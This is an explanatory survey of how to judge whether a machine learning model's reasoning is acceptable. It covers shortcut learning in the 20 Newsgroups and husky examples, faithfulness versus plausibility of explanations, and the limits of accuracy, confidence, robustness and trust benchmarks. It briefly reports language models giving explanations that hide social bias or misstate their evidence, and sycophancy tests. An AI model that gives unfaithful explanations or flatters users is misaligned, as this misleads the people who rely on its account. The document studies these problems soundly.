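# Evaluating whether a machine learning model's reasoning process is acceptable to humans

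## What it means for a model's reasoning to be acceptable

A machine learning model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a message or a photograph, into an output, such as a label. Developers usually judge a model by how often its output is right. Evaluating its reasoning also means asking how the model reached its output and whether people who know the subject would accept that process. This matters in practice because a model can be right for a bad reason, and it then tends to fail wherever that reason stops holding. The problem arises for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and for language models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

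### A classifier with the right answers and the wrong reasons

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. The posts came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages to internet discussion groups of the early 1990s. The classifier was right on 94% of the posts held back from training. They then used LIME, their method for estimating how much each word contributed to a prediction. The words that contributed most included "Posting", "Host" and "Re".

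None of these has anything to do with religion. The developers of scikit-learn, a widely used machine learning library, explain the cause in *ENH Add filters on newsgroup text*, a note on a code change. Messages carried a technical header called NNTP-Posting-Host, which appeared more often in some groups than in others. In the data that Ribeiro and colleagues used, "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belonged to the atheism class. A rule that labels a post "atheism" whenever it contains the word is therefore almost never wrong in this collection, but there is no reason to expect it to work elsewhere.

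The researchers also tested the classifier on 819 web pages about each subject. Its accuracy fell to 57.3%, where random guessing would give 50%. They trained a second version after removing by hand many of the words that would not carry over to other text. This version did worse on the held-out newsgroup posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

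The problem comes from the data more than from any one algorithm. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) describes a random forest, a quite different kind of classifier, that reached 92.4% on the same task, helped by the same quirk. In an example in scikit-learn's *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, removing headers, signatures and quoted passages from the test posts lowers a classifier's F-score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) to about 0.77.

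This example raises three separate questions: whether the classifier's answers are right, whether its reason for them is good, and whether we know its real reason. The answers are mostly right on newsgroup posts, but the reason is not good. The third question is the hardest because nobody observed the reason directly. LIME supplied an estimate, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that such estimates are themselves uncertain. Here, other evidence supports the estimate, though often there is none. The word counts show why the header would be so useful to a classifier, and removing words of that kind improved accuracy on the web pages.

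### The basic terms

A *prediction* is the model's output for one input, such as "atheism" for a particular post. The *reasoning process* is whatever the model computes between receiving the input and giving the prediction. This definition is deliberately broad. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that the field has no standard definition of a model's reasoning process and no standard way to compare two of them. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, reserve "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. Their definition suits language models, but it would exclude the newsgroup classifier, which can rely on a bad reason without taking any intermediate steps.

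A model's reasoning need not resemble a person's to be acceptable. *a geometric calculator*, a case study by Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, traces how the language model Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 back to February. The addition itself may be even less like a person's. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating the helix much as one turns the hand of a clock.

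A *record* is anything a judge sees as evidence of the reasoning process. LIME's output is a *feature attribution*, a record that scores each part of the input by its contribution to the prediction. A *reasoning trace* is the text a language model writes before its final answer.

A *shortcut* is a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no proper connection to that answer. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately created one by training a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On new photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

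*Plausibility* is how convincing a record is to a person. If LIME had highlighted "church" and "gospel" in a post about Christianity, most readers would have found the record plausible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility so that a record can be plausible even if the prediction is wrong or the record misrepresents how the model made it.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately a record reflects what the model relied on. A trace in which Llama counted forward through the calendar, September, October and so on, would be unfaithful if the model had actually added 8 and 6. However, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) found in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* that the most common meaning of the word in work on traces is that each step agrees with the question and the steps before it.

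That second property is close to *validity*, which concerns whether the recorded steps are correct and support the conclusion under the rules of the domain. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of a trace that states that Einstein was born in 1879 and died at 76, then concludes that he died in 1965. That step is invalid because 1879 plus 76 is 1955. Nwadike and colleagues stress that a trace can be both faithful and invalid, because a model may really have relied on a mistake. It may even get the right answer that way. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a 2024 benchmark in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level mathematics, though models have improved a great deal since then.

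Reasoning is *acceptable* if a stated group of people judges that it meets a stated standard. The definition has to include both the group and the standard because people disagree. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers whether explanations written by GPT-3, an early large language model, were acceptable. All three judges accepted 46.3% of the explanations for commonsense questions and 31.5% of those for a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Acceptance correlated somewhat more with good grammar (0.31) than with support for the answer (0.22).

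In that experiment, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct answer and asked it only for an explanation. They had good methodological reasons for this, but it limits the experiment's use for evaluating reasoning, because the judges rated explanations that GPT-3 wrote without working out the answer itself.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, offer the definition that later work on testing classifiers has adopted. A system is trustworthy to a stakeholder in a context if and only if two conditions hold:

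- the system works properly in that context;
- the stakeholder would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

The second condition is hypothetical, so a system can be trustworthy to someone who does not trust it. The condition also makes trustworthiness relative to a person. The same new cancer detection system, with the same error rate, may be trustworthy to an engineer who understands it in detail but not to an oncologist who has no insight into it. "Works properly" is deliberately vague. Kästner and colleagues hold that a hiring system has to be fair to count as working properly, even if its specification doesn't mention fairness.

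Trust, by contrast, is a person's attitude, and it can be misplaced. A judge may trust a racist system for assessing defendants, and an elderly driver may distrust a navigation system that works well. When Ribeiro and colleagues showed the husky classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with training in machine learning, 10 trusted it. After the students saw explanations that highlighted the snow, 3 trusted it.

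In that experiment lower trust was the good outcome, and the researchers knew this only because they had built the classifier to be bad. Miller (2022) argues more generally, in *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?*, that researchers can learn very little from a rise in reported trust if they do not know how far the model deserves trust. The direction of the effect also varies between studies, and neither of the following results shows whether the model's reasoning was good. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports higher trust scores with explanations in each of three formats. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), participants who got no explanation were more positive about the system's correctness than those who got a full one.

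The definition by Kästner and colleagues doesn't mention reasons. Cho, Cousins-Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Trustworthiness Testing for Machine Learning Classifiers*, describe trustworthiness more narrowly, as being "right for the right reasons". The two definitions are connected because knowing a system's reasons is one way to be justified in believing that it works, particularly in a context where nobody has tested it yet. A long record of success in the same context might be another. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) is closer to this second approach. It describes a trustworthy system as one that can uphold commitments set in advance, so reasons matter only if a commitment covers them.

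### What a plausible record allows one to conclude

Cho and colleagues use the plausibility of a record as a proxy for the trustworthiness of the prediction, and they acknowledge that this assumes the record is faithful.

| | Faithful record | Unfaithful record |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible record** | The model relied on something that people find convincing. Its validity still needs a check. | Nothing follows about the model's reasons. The record may be covering a bad one. |
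| **Implausible record** | The model relied on something that looks wrong to people. It may be a shortcut, or a sound method that they do not recognise. | Nothing follows about the model's reasons. The method that produced the record may be at fault. |

The newsgroup record is implausible but, as far as anyone can tell, faithful, and rejecting the classifier was correct. However, a faithful record of how Llama turns August into 8 would also look odd, and that method gives the right month. An odd record is a reason to investigate further, but a judge who treats it as proof of a shortcut will reject some good models.

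Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful record of a model's reasoning may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Matton (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, found that some explanations by language models hid the influence of social bias on the answer, and others misstated which medical evidence had influenced it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that commercial demand for friendly, convincing explanations could make the problem worse.

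A judge also cannot solve this problem by examining the record more closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who understood the model well enough to see that a record was unfaithful would not have needed the record. They also use a thought experiment to argue against judging a record by how useful people find it. Suppose a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, because the highlights that look sensible accompany right answers, but none of the highlights would reflect what the model did.

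So faithfulness needs its own tests, and these are indirect. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, since different tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree. Researchers also disagree about whether LIME is faithful. *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2025) describes feature attributions like LIME's as effective and faithful, while *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) lists LIME among methods that often give plausible but unfaithful explanations. The properties in the table are also matters of degree, although the table divides them sharply. *LExT* (2025) plots language models on a continuous scale for each property, and Jacovi and Goldberg think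 that a perfectly faithful record will probably never exist and that it is therefore more useful to ask whether a record is faithful enough for the purpose.

### One prediction and the whole model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a prediction enough to act on it, which a doctor needs when treating one patient, and trusting a model to behave reasonably once it is in use, which a hospital needs when deciding whether to buy it.

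Tung and colleagues call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the reasoning behind it is plausible. They give the example of a classifier that correctly labelled an Amazon review as negative, but mainly because of words such as "back", "the", "anything" and "through". Removing some of these words flipped the label to positive, although the reviewer still complained that the book was too slow. Inserting "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review flipped its label to negative. A *trustworthiness oracle* is a person or program that sorts correct predictions by whether the reasons behind them are acceptable.

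Tung and colleagues note that finding a model's reasoning acceptable on many single predictions does not show that it is acceptable overall. The model may use other reasons on inputs that nobody examined. The husky classifier, for example, would look fine to anyone who tested it only on wolves in snow and dogs on grass. Finding unacceptable reasoning on even one prediction is more informative, because one faithful record of a shortcut proves that the model uses it at least sometimes. It does not show how often, which a buyer needs to know.

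### How good the judge is

Judges also make mistakes, either by rejecting acceptable reasoning or by accepting unacceptable reasoning. *Sensitivity* is the share of acceptable cases that a judge accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unacceptable cases that a judge rejects. Suppose careful study has settled that, of ten correct predictions, eight rest on acceptable reasons and two on shortcuts. A judge that accepts all ten has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. Another judge accepts six of the eight acceptable cases and rejects both shortcuts, which gives it a sensitivity of 75% and a specificity of 100%.

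| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge who accepts everything | 8/8 = 100% | 0/2 = 0% | 8/10 |
| Judge who rejects four cases | 6/8 = 75% | 2/2 = 100% | 8/10 |

Both judges are right in eight cases out of ten, but the first would never find a shortcut. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference when most cases are acceptable. Which error is worse depends on the use. A hospital, for example, would probably tolerate some false alarms to catch a model that reads the wrong part of a scan.

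### The order of the work

An evaluation begins with ordinary tests, because there is no need to examine the reasoning of a model that gets the answers wrong. The evaluators then set the standard that the reasoning has to meet, before they look at any of it, so that they don't adjust the standard to fit what the model does. Next they obtain a record of the reasoning and check that it reflects what the model did, since judging an unfaithful record would not show whether the model's actual reasoning is acceptable. Human or automatic judges then accept or reject the reasons case by case. The final verdict on the model has to account for the judges' sensitivity and specificity and for the inputs that nobody examined.

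## What accuracy, confidence and robustness tests leave out

Accuracy, confidence and robustness tests score a model's outputs. Some of them still reveal something about its reasons, because relying on a shortcut changes a model's outputs on some inputs. A test can reveal the shortcut only if it includes those inputs, and the usual tests often don't.

### Accuracy on held-out data

Developers usually measure accuracy on held-out data. This can reveal that a model has only memorised its training examples, but not that it relies on a shortcut that works across the whole collection, because the held-out examples come from the same source and contain the same pattern. That is why the newsgroup header still helped on the held-out posts.

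*Beyond Perfect Scores* (Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis, 2026) describes several more serious cases from medicine. Pneumonia detectors trained on one hospital's X-rays did worse at other hospitals because they had learned signs of the hospital instead of signs of the disease. Some COVID-19 detectors relied on the markers that label the left and right sides of the body. Careless data splitting can also inflate test accuracy. A three-dimensional scan consists of many nearly identical slices, and when researchers divided slices from the same scan between the training and test data, accuracy was up to 30% higher than when they kept each scan whole. One review documented leakage between training and test data in 294 papers.

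Testing on data from another source helps, as testing on web pages did for the newsgroup classifier. But a fall in accuracy doesn't show what failed to carry over, and the new examples might just be harder. The test also works only if the new source lacks the shortcut, so data from a second hospital with the same habits as the first would not expose it.

Another problem with language models is that the test questions may be in the training text. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish two degrees of this. If the training text contained the questions themselves, the model may answer correctly from memory. If it contained many questions of the same type but not the test questions, the model may be completing a familiar pattern. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems of some kind may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may not need to. Some test questions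 never required reasoning. Nwadike and colleagues give the example of a question that asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are, for which the right option is "populated areas".

Accuracy is also uninformative when one answer is much more common than the other. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of cases from the European Court of Human Rights, always answering "violation" would be right 77% of the time. Accuracy matched that figure in two of the study's three settings and exceeded it by one case in the third, but the quality of the legal reasoning differed markedly between settings. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a survey, notes more generally that a score for final answers cannot show whether a right answer relied on unsupported reasoning, or where the error behind a wrong answer began.

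### Confidence

Most classifiers give a probability along with each label, and the probability of the chosen label is the model's *confidence*. A prediction can have high confidence and still rest on bad reasons. A model that relies on a shortcut as dependable as the newsgroup header will be very confident, and within that collection it will usually be right. The classifier that labeled the Amazon review negative because of words such as "back" and "through" was also highly confident.

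Tung and colleagues assembled about 8,000 correct predictions from several kinds of text classifier, each labelled for whether the words behind it were acceptable. Among predictions with a confidence of 0.8 or more, between 2% and 29% rested on unrelated words, depending on the collection. Among those below 0.8, between 51% and 92% rested on acceptable words. High confidence gives some indication that the words are acceptable, since they were for 76% to 99% of the predictions above 0.9, but they were also acceptable for about 86% of all the predictions.

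One study tested confidence as a trustworthiness oracle, accepting a prediction only if the model's confidence was at least 0.9. It used that threshold because it gave the best balance between wrongly accepting predictions and wrongly rejecting them.

| Texts | Correct predictions | With unacceptable reasons | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts and film reviews | 358 | 47 | 83.6% | 34.0% |
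| Posts about mental health | 1,945 | 739 | 54.3% | 73.2% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 304 | 64.5% | 60.5% |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 45 | 95.9% | 20.0% |
| Six further collections, including reviews and news | 245 | 19 | 92.5% | 10.5% |

If a judge accepts and rejects at random, sensitivity and specificity add up to 100% on average. Here the sums range from 103% to about 128%, so confidence carries some information but not much. In the last row, confidence scores identified 2 of the 19 bad cases.

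These figures depend on how the researchers decided which reasons were acceptable. For mental health and hate speech, they accepted a prediction if human annotators had also marked at least half of the words that the explanation method picked out. An unfaithful explanation or an incomplete set of marks would produce a wrong label. The percentages are therefore rough, but the errors would have to be numerous and follow a particular pattern for confidence to be a good indicator of whether a model's reasons are acceptable.

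### Robustness to small changes

A robustness test changes an input in ways that should not matter and checks whether the prediction stays the same. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) distinguishes two common kinds. Adversarial robustness tests use changes chosen to fool the model, while out-of-distribution tests use inputs that differ substantially from the training data.

Tung and colleagues ran adversarial tests on the Amazon review, first with TextAttack, a standard toolkit, and then by manually replacing the ten most influential words with synonyms from a dictionary database, such as "by" for "through" and "whatsoever" for "anything". The classifier labelled every version negative, so the prediction was robust by the usual standard. Yet the label flipped when they deleted some of those words, and inserting the same words into a favourable review flipped its label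 too.

It is a little odd that the label changed when "through" was deleted but not when it was replaced with the synonym "by". The classifier may represent synonyms so similarly that "by" had the same effect as "through". If so, a synonym attack preserves the shortcut as well as the meaning.

Deletions and insertions are also small changes, and a broader robustness test could have included them, but it is hard to know which words to delete or insert. The researchers also built TOKI, a program that automatically judges whether the words behind a prediction suit its class, and used its findings to guide an attack. The guided attack succeeded 36.2% of the time on Amazon reviews, compared with 18.7% for a standard attack. On newsgroup posts, the success rates were nearly the same, at 45.8% for the guided attack and 45.6% for the standard one.

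Good reasons do not guarantee robustness either. One classifier labeled a text positive mainly because of the words "entertaining" and "unbelievable", and replacing "entertaining" with "humorous" changed its prediction. Relying on "entertaining" is sensible, but the classifier had learned too narrow a concept to cover "humorous" as well.

### Fairness

Some fairness tests compare rates, such as the shares of men and women whom a hiring model recommends. Equal rates reveal little about the model's reasons, since it could recommend 30% of each group based on the typeface of their applications. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also holds that neither high overall accuracy nor equal numbers establish fairness.

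Other tests change only the stated demographic group in the input. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language models in mental health, uses variations of this sort. They test one possible reason for the model's output, because if the advice consistently changes when only the patient's stated sex changes, the model is relying on sex. But they cover only the attributes that the tester varies. A model that infers ethnicity from a postcode could pass a test that changes only the stated ethnicity, and a model using a shortcut that affects every group equally would also pass.

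### Trustworthiness benchmarks for language models

Researchers combine such tests into benchmarks that score a language model on several properties. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, introduced TrustGen, which gives language models scores out of 100 for truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics and advanced AI risk. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average of the 19 models tested, at 82.75. For 16 of the models, the published fairness score matches the privacy score to two decimal places, which looks like a copying error, so small differences between the averages mean little.

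None of TrustGen's seven scores measures a model's reasons. The guidelines that accompany TrustGen call for transparency and accountability, but the benchmark does not measure them. The paper's table comparing it with more than 40 other language model benchmarks has no column for reasons or explanations. TrustLLM, an influential predecessor, also leaves transparency and accountability untested. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024) notes that TrustLLM sets out principles for eight dimensions but tests six.

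Accuracy, confidence and robustness tests leave out transparency and explainability, which is strange given how people define trustworthiness. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models*, found 18 definitions of trust or trustworthiness in the literature, and the properties that came up most were transparency, explainability and reliability. The tests probably leave out the first two partly because nobody has agreed on how to measure them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists the lack of a standard measure of faithfulness for written reasoning among the field's gaps.

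Some parts of these benchmarks come closer to testing a model's reasons. TrustGen's truthfulness score, for example, includes tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If a model changes a correct answer because the user disagrees, the test exposes a bad reason for the change. Like the fairness tests, though, sycophancy tests only detect a bad reason that their designers thought of in advance.

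Average scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with trustworthiness. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used average accuracy on TrustLLM's tests of ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness as their indicator of trustworthiness. When they compressed the language model Llama 3.1 8B by setting at least half of its weights to zero, its ethics score fell from 81% to 60% and its robustness score from 72% to 47%, but its fairness score doubled from 36% to 72%. It is more likely that the compression changed the model's answers in a way that happened to suit the fairness questions than that it taught the model to treat people fairly, but the score alone is not enough to tell.

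Huang and colleagues warn that a high TrustGen score does not make a model trustworthy in every context. The benchmarks are useful for finding particular kinds of bad behaviour, and a model that leaks private data needs fixing whatever reasoning led to the leak.

### Test sets that isolate one condition

It is possible to learn more about reasons from behaviour alone by designing the inputs for that purpose. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, do this for tasks where the correct rule is known. They compare their method to unit testing, in which programmers check one component of a program at a time. It has three steps:

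1. Measure ordinary accuracy, and continue only if it is high enough.
2. With the help of experts, build test sets that each target one part of the rule.
3. Measure how the model does on each of these sets, and compare its outputs with the correct ones.

The main example is a fictional welfare benefit for people visiting a spouse in hospital, which Trevor Bench-Capon devised for a 1993 study. An applicant must meet six conditions: be of pensionable age (60 for women, 65 for men), have paid at least four of the last five contributions, be the patient's spouse, not be absent from the UK, have no more than £3,000, and live under 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or 50 miles or more away if not. Each artificial applicant had 12 relevant features and 52 irrelevant ones.

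To isolate the age condition, the researchers generated applicants who met the other five conditions and varied only in age and sex. A network that has not learned the age condition cannot rely on the others to classify these applicants. They isolated the distance condition in the same way. The table shows the accuracy of their simplest network, averaged over 50 runs.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
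|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 applicants; ineligible ones often fail several conditions | 99.0% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 applicants of the same kind | 99.8% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 applicants; ineligible ones fail exactly one condition | 96.1% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 applicants of the same kind | 99.6% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The network in the first row was right 99% of the time but had learned almost nothing about either condition. On the distance cases, half of which were eligible, it did no better than a program that approves everyone. Its accuracy on the ordinary data was high because ineligible applicants there failed about four of the six conditions on average, so a network that checked only four conditions could still classify almost 99% of the cases correctly.

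Changing the data so that each ineligible applicant failed only one condition helped a lot, while adding more data of the original kind helped only a little. With 2,400 applicants, the change also lowered accuracy on the ordinary test. Anyone choosing by that accuracy would have picked the network that ignored two conditions, much as with the two newsgroup classifiers.

The researchers' other legal example uses a real law. Under Dutch tort law, a person has to repair damage only if several conditions hold, one of which is that the act is imputable to that person. The researchers reduced the law to ten yes-or-no features, which gives 1,024 possible cases, and trained networks on 500 examples covering about a third of those cases. Accuracy was 98% to 99% on the general test and 91% to 94% on the cases that isolated imputability. But 87.5% of the latter cases involve a duty to repair, so a network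 that always found a duty would be right 87.5% of the time. When the act was not imputable, the correct output was 0, meaning no duty, but the networks' average output was 0.875.

Steging and colleagues conclude that the networks got 87.5% of these cases wrong and largely ignored imputability. Their accuracy figures imply a somewhat lower error rate, between about 50% and 75%. Either rate would be alarming to someone wrongly held liable. Networks trained on all the possible cases made almost no such mistakes, but the researchers point out that a lookup table could replace the network if every case were available.

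### Shuffling the labels

Wadduwage and colleagues offer a test that does not require a known rule. It addresses a common problem in biomedical data, where thousands of measurements may come from only a few sources. A study might photograph thousands of bacteria from ten samples, five of them resistant to antibiotics. Because all the bacteria from one sample have the same label, a network can do well by learning to recognise the ten samples and matching each one to its label. This would not help it classify bacteria from a new sample.

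The test starts by supposing that the images contain no sign of resistance. If so, the true labels should be no easier to learn than arbitrary ones. The researchers train and test a network on the true labels. They then shuffle the labels among the samples, keeping one label for all the bacteria from the same sample, and train and test again. They repeat this for every possible assignment of labels, or for a large number of them, and calculate

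p = (number of assignments with accuracy at least as high as with the true labels) ÷ (number of assignments).

A small p-value means the true labels were unusually easy to learn, which is evidence that the images contain something related to those labels. A large p-value means the network learned arbitrary labels about as well as the true ones. Because the count includes the true assignment, p cannot be lower than 1 divided by the number of assignments. Ten samples split five and five have 252 possible assignments, so the minimum is about 0.004.

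The researchers tested the method on images of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. A small network reached 98.5% accuracy, but p was 0.91. The network could recognise the digits, so it could learn almost any way of dividing them into two classes. When the researchers rotated the digits in one class by about 45 degrees, accuracy rose only to 99.9%, but p fell to 0.008.

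They then turned to bacteria, using microscope images for the first three tasks below and light spectra for the rest.

| Task | Accuracy | p-value | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance | 72.0% | 0.312 | 0.004 |
| Gram-positive or Gram-negative | 76.1% | 0.340 | 0.008 |
| Which of two species | 77.0% | 0.048 | 0.008 |
| Which of two antibiotic groups, simple network | 75.0% | 0.105 | 0.0002 |
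| Which of two antibiotic groups, improved network | 77.8% | 0.001 | 0.0002 |
| Methicillin resistance, simple network | 80.2% | 0.800 | 0.100 |

The task with the highest accuracy in the table, 80.2%, also has the worst p-value. The network did at least as well on eight of the ten possible labellings, so a hospital that looked only at the accuracy might mistakenly think it had a promising test for MRSA, the methicillin-resistant form of *Staphylococcus aureus*. But the task had only five samples, so p could not have fallen below 0.1 even if the spectra contained a perfect sign of resistance. The result is a good reason not to trust the network, but it is weak evidence that no such sign exists.

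A high p-value can also reflect the choice of network. On the two antibiotic groups, the simple network failed at the usual threshold of 0.05 and the improved one passed. On the rotated digits, a different type of network was 97.2% accurate but gave a p-value of 0.34, even though the rotation was present in the data. The researchers suspected that this network was too powerful for the task, and a much smaller version gave 0.012. An evaluator who tries several networks until one passes would need to account for the repeated attempts when interpreting the p-value.

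The test also takes a lot of computing time, because it requires training a new network for every assignment. One of the bacterial tasks took almost 11 hours without pretraining. Fully retraining a large language model hundreds of times would be infeasible.

### Shortcuts that nobody thought to test for

Wadduwage and colleagues go too far when they interpret a low p-value as a sign that the classifier has found a true relationship that will generalise. In their own checks, the test counted a rotation as signal, although it was an arbitrary mark they had added to one group. It did the same with a red tint in a similar experiment with pictures of clothes. If a laboratory had photographed all its resistant samples on a different microscope, the test would count the difference between microscopes as signal too. The husky classifier would probably also pass, since snow did distinguish the wolves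 from the huskies in its training photographs. The test can therefore expose a network that has merely memorised its sources, but it cannot distinguish a proper reason from a shortcut that lines up with the labels.

Rule-based test sets can make that distinction, but only for the conditions that someone decides to isolate. They would detect a network that ignores imputability, but they could miss one that follows the rule in most cases and also relies on an irrelevant feature, unless the tester varies that feature. With 64 listed features, a tester could vary each in turn, but photographs and book reviews don't come with such a list.

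Many tasks also have no known rule. Nobody can write down the conditions that make a review negative, for example. Even in law, the artificial cases leave out much of the difficulty. Their features already state such things as whether the act violated a statutory duty, which a real court has to work out from the evidence. Testers can still check the parts of a task that they understand, such as whether a classifier responds to "not" before "good". *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025) instead gives language models artificial tasks with a known structure, but success on those would not show that a model reasons the same way about ordinary text.

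A tester who had not seen the list of influential words would have had little reason to build a test set around the word "Posting".

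## Choosing the standard the reasoning must meet

Knowing that a classifier relied on the word "Posting" helps only someone who can judge whether that is a good reason. Here the judgment is easy, because almost nobody would defend "Posting" as a sign of atheism. A model is harder to judge when it uses a real pattern no person had noticed, or reaches the right diagnosis in a way no doctor would. Evaluators can choose among four main standards. They can require the reasoning to resemble the reasons people would give, to follow the norms of a profession, or to be valid under the rules of the domain, or they can require only that the model be reliable, however it reasons.

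### Reasons that people would give

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two sources of trust. Intrinsic trust comes from seeing how a model reasons and finding that it fits one's own idea of how to make such a decision. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, such as its results on a test. In this account, either kind is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Requiring a model's reasons to resemble people's reasons is a way of seeking intrinsic trust.

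The best argument for this standard is that people know things about the world that are not in the training data. A reader who has never seen the newsgroup collection knows that a technical header has no lasting link to religious belief, and that "church" will still indicate Christianity on a web page. So human reasons are evidence about which patterns will hold in new data. The standard also works for tasks with no written rules, such as judging film reviews.

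The main objection is that people's reasons are not always good. Judges may accept a prejudice they share with the model, or reject a sound method because they don't recognise it. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw a related distinction between two tasks for moral questions. The first is to predict the judgements j that a population π would give on a question q, written P(j | q, π). The second is to reach a judgement and justify it by applying the principles of a moral theory to the relevant features of the case. A model can do well at either task and badly at the other. For example, if most of a population holds a mistaken view, a model that copies the population will sound human but give the wrong answer.

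### Sound reasoning that people might reject

An experiment on image classifiers illustrates the worry about unfamiliar methods especially clearly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) altered photographs so slightly that people would barely notice, but enough to make a trained classifier assign them to a different class. They then labelled each photograph with that wrong class, so every dog might be labelled "frog". A person looking at the collection would think all the labels were wrong.

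The researchers trained a new classifier on these photographs and tested it on ordinary ones with correct labels. It reached 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes, even though the visible content of its training photographs consistently pointed to the wrong answer. It must have learned from the faint patterns, which must also occur in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that classifiers use features that are predictive but mean nothing to people. They add that an explanation designed to look meaningful to people may hide some of what the model relies on.

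One reply is that a feature can be predictive without being safe to rely on. A tiny change can reverse the features in this experiment, so a person would have a good practical reason to reject them in a system that reads road signs. Another reply is that not every such pattern is real. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed alterations that fool a classifier, but a new classifier trained on the altered images learns nothing that carries over to ordinary photographs. An evaluator therefore needs separate evidence for each unfamiliar feature.

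People can also change their minds. A radiologist who sees that a strange pattern predicts disease at twenty hospitals may come to accept it, but would do so because of the evidence that it is reliable, with no regard to whether it resembles human reasons. The objection therefore seems to succeed against making resemblance a strict requirement, but it is much weaker against treating a lack of resemblance as a reason for further tests.

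### The norms of a profession

Professions have norms about what their members should consider and what to write down. A doctor with a breathless patient, for example, should consider the dangerous causes even when a harmless one is more likely. Such norms often contain lessons from past failures that an outsider would not know. They also allow colleagues to check a decision long before anyone learns the outcome.

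However, professions developed these norms for people. Listing alternative diagnoses helps a doctor who might otherwise settle on one too early. A language model may produce the same list because medical text usually contains one, and the list may have no effect on its answer. Professional reasoning can also be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) argues that confidence in plausible theories of disease has sometimes made it harder to abandon harmful treatments.

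### Validity under the rules of the domain

Validity depends much less on what the judge finds familiar. Llama's month arithmetic is valid, whether or not anyone would do it that way. A computer-checked proof is valid even if mathematicians find it bizarre. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators of language models to focus mainly on validity and faithfulness.

Many domains, such as film reviewing, have no complete set of rules to check the reasoning against, and even in law, courts have to interpret the terms of statutes. In medicine, it may be easier to check the inference from the findings to the diagnosis than to check the findings themselves. In ethics, people disagree about the rules. Kierans and colleagues point out that a utilitarian adds up the harms to everyone affected, while a Kantian will not use a person merely as a means, whatever the total. Two valid arguments can therefore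 reach opposite conclusions, so the evaluator has to say which theory the model was supposed to apply.

### Reliability alone

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that people should try to understand how a model behaves instead of how it works. Shen starts from a "contract", which specifies the inputs on which someone will rely on the model, the tasks it has to perform on them, and what counts as success. Any evidence about the model's behaviour is a "behaviour certificate", whether it is a test result or a mathematical proof. The model's trustworthiness is then a probability:

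P(the model fulfils the contract | the behaviour certificates).

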